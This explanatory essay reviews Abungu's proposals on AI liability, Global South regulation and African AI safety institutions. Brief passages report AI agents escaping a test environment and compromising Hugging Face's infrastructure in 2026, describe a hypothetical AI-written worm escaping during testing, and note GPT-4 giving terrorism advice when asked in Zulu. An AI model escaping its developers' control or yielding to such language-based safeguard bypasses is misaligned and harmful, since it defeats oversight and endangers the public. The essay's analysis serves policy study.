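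The following illustration uses invented numbers. A careless developer causes $200 million of harm, and courts find it at fault 20 per cent of the time under ordinary rules and 70 per cent under a reverse burden of proof. The last column repeats the calculation for a developer with $5 billion in assets that causes a $50 billion disaster. The figures exclude insurance and legal costs, and assume that the victims can prove causation.

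| Rule | Chance of having to pay | Expected payment, $200 million of harm | Expected payment, $50 billion of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault | 20% | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Fault with a reverse burden | 70% | $140 million | $3.5 billion |
| Strict liability | 100% | $200 million | $5 billion |

For the smaller accident, reversing the burden of proof closes $100 million of the $160 million gap between ordinary fault and strict liability. It also spares a developer that can prove it was careful, which would owe the full $200 million under strict liability. For the disaster, victims recover at most $5 billion under any rule, leaving at least nine-tenths of their losses uncompensated.

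Weil designed his punitive damages to fill that last gap. Suppose that ten near misses happen for every such disaster, each causing $200 million of harm. Courts would have to add $4.5 billion to each award to cover the missing $45 billion, which the company could barely pay. With only five near misses, courts would have to add $9 billion to each award, which the company couldn't pay. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that his method fails for disasters preceded by few near misses.

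*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is another obstacle to Weil's awards, which would depend largely on danger to people outside the lawsuit. In that case, the US Supreme Court held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring such people. Courts would also have to estimate the size of a catastrophe that never happened. In a reply published by LawAI, Weil called this a formidable challenge but said it was not unique to liability.

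Abungu's rule does not address harms of this size. Van der Merwe and colleagues concluded that governments need to regulate such risks in advance. The licensing duties in Abungu's human-rights essay would do this.

### The forecast and what happened

The third argument was political. Abungu and the co-author gave strict liability less than a 15 per cent chance of success, citing the race between the United States and China, British fears of discouraging developers, and the lack of agreement about how dangerous AI is. They thought advocates should push for proposals with more than a 40 per cent chance.

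They didn't explain how they reached these numbers or say which country and period they meant, so nobody can score the forecast properly. The 40 per cent rule is also doubtful, because a proposal with a 15 per cent chance is still the better choice if it would do more than about 2.7 times as much good as one with a 40 per cent chance. They gave no odds for their own proposal.

Their main evidence was the European Commission's draft AI Liability Directive of 2022, which kept fault-based liability although the European Parliament had asked for strict liability for some systems. The draft would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a breach of duty had caused the harm. The authors thought the Commission had rejected strict liability partly because it didn't believe the risk was very high. The Commission gave somewhat different reasons, which the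 Future of Life Institute quoted: national legal traditions varied, and AI products that could endanger the public at large were "not yet widely available on the market". The second is a reason to delay strict liability, and it becomes weaker as such products spread.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw even this mild directive. It saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. Civil-society groups protested in CDT's *AILD withdrawal Joint Open Letter* (2025) and asked the Commission to start work on new rules at once. The authors were right that strict liability would struggle, but a fault-based rule weaker than their proposal also failed.

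Support for strict liability also continued after the withdrawal. In July 2025, a study for the European Parliament recommended a dedicated strict liability regime, as Inside Privacy reported in *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*.

The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in October 2024. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Liability does not require fault, but the claimant must prove a defect. A court can presume one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

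This is a problem for the forecast. European courts judge a product by the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a manufacturer can lose even if it took reasonable care. This counts against one reply Abungu could make, that proving a defect amounts to proving fault.

The United States has no national AI liability law, only a patchwork of state laws, as The Fulcrum's *Who's Responsible When AI Causes Harm?* describes. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would apply product liability to AI systems. It would create strict liability for unreasonably dangerous systems, according to *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a post on the law firm Leake & Andersson's blog. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

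California took smaller steps in 2025. AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, much as Arnold had recommended. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Breaking a safety statute can be powerful evidence of negligence, so laws like SB 53 could make fault easier to prove. These laws are close to what Abungu wanted advocates to work on, and California passed them while strict liability was still only a proposal in Congress.

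The essay acknowledged that the odds could change if AI caused harmful events. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (LawAI 2026).

The risk of AI agents escaping their developers' control has now materialised. The essay's narrower point still holds, since none of these incidents was a global catastrophe. The incidents also do not show that strict liability is necessary. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a case in which an AI model wrote a computer worm during testing, and the worm escaped and damaged millions of machines. They thought the developer might well be liable under existing negligence law.

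The incidents are also relevant to another commenter's concern that, under strict liability, companies might stop disclosing dangerous capabilities and accidents if every disclosure could lead to a claim. Abungu agreed, and saw the same thing happening with reports of cyberattacks. After the 2026 disclosures, Arnold said that voluntary reports had proven insufficient and called for mandatory reporting, with powers to investigate serious incidents. Abungu's rule needs these measures as much as strict liability does, because people who never learn that an AI system harmed them can't sue under either.

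## Treaties, national regulation and African institutions

The human-rights complaint and the liability rules would mainly affect the United States and companies based there. In the 2023 preprint, Abungu and two colleagues asked what other governments could do. Most writers on catastrophic AI risk focused on the United States, China and Europe. Abungu and his colleagues thought these writers wrongly assumed that Global South countries could play only a marginal part.

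They argued that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could matter in four ways. Companies might train dangerous models on computers there, or hire people there to give the feedback used in training. Local developers might modify powerful, openly released models. Their governments might also influence international rules, as they had on climate change and drug patents.

### Training on local computers

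The authors thought it "fairly likely" that some Global South countries would be able to train highly capable AI on their own machines, and India was their main example. Its government had built 18 supercomputers, the best of which, AIRAWAT, ranked 75th in the world in 2023. The chipmaker Nvidia and the Indian company Reliance Industries planned to build something more powerful.

AIRAWAT was further from the frontier than its rank of 75th suggests. India rated the machine at 410 petaflops for AI work, or 4.1 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. At 40 per cent of its rated speed, AIRAWAT would have needed almost four years to do as many.

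Companies can also rent space in data centres whose owners supply the power and cooling. Abungu and colleagues cited an estimate that 325 to 1,400 data centres worldwide were large enough for an AI supercomputer, meaning able to draw at least 10 megawatts. Some of their evidence that Global South sites qualified was poor. They pointed to a 10-megawatt solar farm serving Amazon's data centre in South Africa, but the solar farm's size doesn't show how much power the data centre can draw. Their better evidence was that Amazon and Microsoft had each announced more than a gigawatt of capacity for India over ten years.

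OpenAI trained GPT-4 in Iowa, so the authors also had to explain why a company would train a model so far from home. They argued that distance matters less for training a model than for serving its users, and that data-protection laws might force companies to train locally.

The largest sites are still in the United States. Epoch AI's "What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap" (November 2026) estimated that one of China's biggest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. A 10-megawatt site is now far too small to train a leading model, but the argument about rented space has held up better. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asia, where they could use Nvidia chips that American export controls keep out of China. The authors had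 expected cheap land and data laws to move training abroad, and hadn't mentioned export controls.

They proposed rules that varied with who owned the computers. Anyone training a large model on a state supercomputer would have to report the run in detail, and pause it if the model showed both significant capabilities and misalignment. Private owners of supercomputers would report large runs and check who their customers were, as banks do. For rented data centres, governments would inspect them at random, heavily penalise failures to report, and cooperate with American or international regulators.

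Inspections would suit the South-East Asian case well, because the host government can enter a building that American officials can't. But a company can move to a country that doesn't inspect. The authors described Global South governments as "a lot more desperate to attract investment" and gave this as a reason to expect more data centres there, but it is also a reason to expect lax inspections.

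### Paid human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Some of this work happens in poorer countries. Sama, a San Francisco firm with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India, labelled data for OpenAI and reportedly paid Kenyan workers about $13 to $16 a day. The authors acknowledged the limits of this evidence. OpenAI hired 40 people of unclear nationality through online platforms for one important study, and Anthropic used mostly American workers for another.

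Abungu and colleagues proposed a higher minimum wage and more psychological support for these workers, and higher taxes on the firms that employ them. Feedback would then cost more, which would make highly capable AI harder to build. Donors could use aid and loan conditions to persuade reluctant governments to impose the taxes. The authors conceded that the leading AI companies might be rich enough to pay the extra cost.

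This is the weakest of their proposals. Developers use human feedback to make models refuse harmful requests, so taxing it could make models less safe instead of reducing their number. They avoided this problem by assuming that companies wouldn't want to release a severely misaligned model. Companies could also move the work to another country. Better pay and support are good labour policy, but they are unlikely to prevent a catastrophe.

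These countries also have less leverage now. Developers do much of their reinforcement learning on tasks a computer can grade, such as mathematics and programming, and use AI systems to judge other answers. People still write and grade difficult examples, but specialists do more of that work. The authors foresaw that AI feedback might replace some human feedback, though they expected people to keep a major role.

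### Modified open models

A developer who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can fine-tune it by training it further on new data. This was cheap by 2023. One technique cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 gigabytes to 48, so a single graphics processor was enough. India had many developers who could do it. According to a Stanford index that the authors cited, Indian developers contributed 24.2 per cent of AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and US developers contributed 14 per cent.

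It is less clear that fine-tuning can make a weak model dangerous. The paper described Vicuna, a chatbot that researchers made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4 rated its answers at 92 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. More careful tests found that such models mostly copied ChatGPT's style and lacked its knowledge, although a later model, Orca, which learned from a stronger model's explanations, did better. The more plausible danger is that someone removes the safeguards from an already powerful model.

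The authors' proposed rules would require developers who fine-tune the most advanced models to assess the risks and report them to a government agency. A modified model that matched the leading ones would need built-in monitoring and a controlled release. If the assessment found a severe risk or great uncertainty, the developer would need permission to release the model. The authors acknowledged that this requires a capable regulator, and cited tax enforcement in countries like India and Singapore as evidence that such governments can run one when they care enough.

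The rules would be harder to enforce than income tax, because income usually leaves records, while someone with one graphics processor can fine-tune a model without anybody noticing. They would mostly affect companies that want to sell a product openly. That is still worthwhile, but it leaves out the people most likely to misuse a model.

The authors expected Meta to be an important supplier of open models. The strongest ones now come from China, and even American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models, as The Record (November 2026) reported in "US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen". American law can't stop a Chinese company from releasing a model in China. Rules in the countries where people modify the models therefore matter more, but there are now a great many such countries.

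### Bargaining over treaties

The argument for influence over treaties is mostly historical. At the 2015 Paris climate talks, India insisted that rich countries should do more because they had caused most of the problem and had the most room to cut emissions. The Paris Agreement says developed countries should lead with absolute cuts across their whole economies, but only encourages developing countries to move towards such targets.

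The drug-patent case began with a 1994 trade agreement that required countries to protect patents for at least 20 years. During the AIDS epidemic, African governments and their allies asked for a special meeting on access to medicines. In the 2001 Doha Declaration, World Trade Organization members confirmed that a government may let another company make a patented drug without the patent owner's consent, and may decide the grounds for doing so. A 2003 decision allowed countries without drug factories to import such medicines.

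These cases show that poorer countries can win concessions when they act together. But in both cases they won more freedom for themselves, whereas preventing an AI catastrophe would require stricter rules for everyone who might build a dangerous system. The same coalition could just as easily demand exemptions from AI rules. A concession can also achieve little in practice. Hardly anyone has used the 2003 import scheme, and its best-known use is a Canadian company's supply of HIV drugs to Rwanda.

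Abungu and colleagues saw the danger of exemptions. If governments come to believe that highly capable AI is essential for development, they may support weak international rules and relax their own privacy and labour laws. They recommended including these countries in negotiations from the start and holding conferences to teach officials about the risks, though conferences seem a modest response to the promise of much faster economic growth.

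They cited several recent designs for international AI institutions and complained that none of this work seemed to explore how Global South countries could affect its success. In one of these, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries, not individual companies, for meeting minimum standards. National regulators would still deal with the companies. Participating states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling them specialised chips.

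This would help stop companies from moving to countries that don't inspect data centres, because a country that refused to regulate them could lose access to chips and markets. The 2023 preprint's reporting and inspection rules are roughly what a country would need to be certified, so the two proposals work better together.

Certification could also hurt countries with weak regulators. One of its models is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries that fall short. South Africa and Nigeria were both on its "grey list" from 2023 to 2025. Trager and colleagues tried to reduce this burden by having the new organisation monitor companies on behalf of states that wanted help, and by giving countries without leading AI companies seats on its board. They hoped a global summit could lead to agreement on the structure within six months.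 Governments have since held several summits but haven't created the organisation.

### AI built abroad

The 2024 policy paper asked what highly capable AI could do to people in the Global South, wherever it was built. Abungu and colleagues described six dangers:

- **Poverty.** Companies in rich countries could automate the call-centre and computing work they now send abroad, and later factory work too.
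- **War.** Foreign powers could supply AI weapons to armed groups, much as they have reportedly supplied drones to both sides in Sudan.
- **Dictatorship.** Rulers could watch everyone cheaply and use weapons that, unlike soldiers, don't refuse orders on grounds of conscience.
- **Manipulation.** People in several developing countries trust AI more than people in rich countries do, which could make them easier to manipulate.
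- **Loss of culture.** Models trained mostly on Western data and Western judgements could displace local values.
- **Mass death.** Misaligned AI could kill very many people, or even everyone.

The authors thought domestic rules would offer limited protection. If people can use a model over the internet, they can get around a national block with a virtual private network, which hides their location. Even China's firewall doesn't stop everyone. A government could try to slow down the data centres running the model, but it might not know which ones to target, and they may be in another country.

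They also thought regulators lacked money and expertise, and they knew of no Global South regulator that had investigated the use of AI in its society. Brazil comes close to a counterexample. In July 2024 its data-protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI, and it lifted the ban the next month after Meta agreed to changes.

The 2023 preprint relied heavily on domestic rules, but it was about building AI at home, which requires a data centre, a labelling firm or a team of developers that a government can often find and inspect. The policy paper was about using AI built abroad, which requires only an internet connection. The two papers also focused on different countries. The preprint used India and Singapore to show that Global South governments can regulate well, while the policy paper left Singapore out and stressed how weak many other governments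 there are.

The policy paper still dismisses domestic law too quickly. A virtual private network gets around a block, but it doesn't protect a bank or hospital that has broken a rule about how it may use AI, because such organisations have offices and assets in the country. Domestic law is much less useful against dictatorship, since the government itself would be misusing AI.

Abungu and colleagues recommended that governments appoint expert groups to study highly capable AI specifically, make sure that national and regional policies address its risks, and form coalitions to press AI companies and Western governments to take those risks seriously. They don't say what the policies should contain or what a coalition could offer or threaten. The preprint's rules for data centres would be one answer, at least for countries that have something AI companies need.

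### African institutions

The 2025 Brookings piece was more specific about who should act. African leaders had just endorsed an Africa AI Council, an initiative of the Smart Africa alliance of 40 African countries. Wiaterek and colleagues wanted the council to immediately convene a temporary working group of experts to develop a common African position and speak for the council at international meetings. A permanent task force would then check whether AI models in use in Africa met its safety standards, and study how the risks might appear in particular countries.

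Their case for a regional body rested mainly on speed and cost. Other advisers expected national AI governance to take 12 to 24 months or longer to build, and few countries had enough experts. Abungu and his co-authors suggested building on existing groups, including his ILINA Program. That is reasonable because few such groups exist, but Abungu had an interest in the recommendation. The council was also a doubtful choice for this work, since they themselves expected it to focus on economic growth and avoid heavy regulation.

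Abungu was later one of 25 authors of a broader plan by Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. They cited an index in which only 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, and only Kenya showed it from government policy, government action and outside groups alike. They made five proposals:

- an approach to AI policy based on human rights, with priority for the most vulnerable people;
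- an African AI Safety Institute to test models and study risks;
- public education about AI;
- a system to detect deepfakes and disinformation early, with tests in at least 25 African languages;
- a yearly African Union forum on AI safety, with a mandate of at least ten years.

The forum would publish an annual report, draft model regulations and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of African countries. This is the closest any of these papers comes to explaining how a coalition would get results. In its AI strategy, the African Union had already called for a yearly conference, so the idea had some official support. The institute would be harder to set up. Africa has less than one per cent of the world's supercomputers, and the authors acknowledged that this makes it difficult to run complex tests on the most advanced models.

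The African Union has now appointed an advisory group on AI, peace, security and governance, and the University of Cape Town has an AI safety hub. Kenya belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, and its communications regulator supervises trials of new AI applications. But there was apparently still no continental institute in July 2026, when Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, called for one under the African Union.

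### Present harms

Orembo works at the think tank Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She accepts that powerful models might deceive people or help someone make a biological weapon, but she criticizes safety institutes for concentrating on these "model risks" and neglecting "deployment risks", which depend on where and how people use a system. For example, a lender's software may deny credit to informal workers, or a welfare system may cut off someone who has no way to appeal. A UN scientific panel found that translation systems had turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides".

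A model can therefore pass every test for catastrophic risk and still do serious harm in a country with weak courts and little data in its own languages. Orembo also argued that common safety measures assume strong institutions. Publishing a report on a model's risks, for example, achieves little where no regulator, court or newspaper can act on it.

Abungu's papers answer part of this. The 2023 preprint ends by calling catastrophic AI risk one of several important concerns, not obviously the most important. Most of the dangers in the 2024 policy paper are worse versions of existing problems, and Segun and colleagues discuss online abuse of women, job losses and electronic waste alongside loss of control.

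In their 2026 preprint on African safety tests, Ireri and colleagues go further by also rejecting the assumption that a model that passes tests in one place is safe in another. They want testers to consider how an AI failure would combine with weak infrastructure and limited government capacity. But they count harms as severe risks only if they arrive fast enough to overwhelm a society's ability to cope. Orembo's main examples cause harm slowly. A lender that gradually excludes millions of people would probably fall outside the definition, however much harm it did.

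The disagreement is therefore mostly about what a new African institute should test first. Orembo's priorities look more practical, because access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements with companies, while African researchers can already test the systems that local banks and clinics use. Testing in African languages would serve both purposes. Wiaterek and colleagues noted that GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when asked in Zulu, and researchers could use the same tests to find mistranslated medical instructions.
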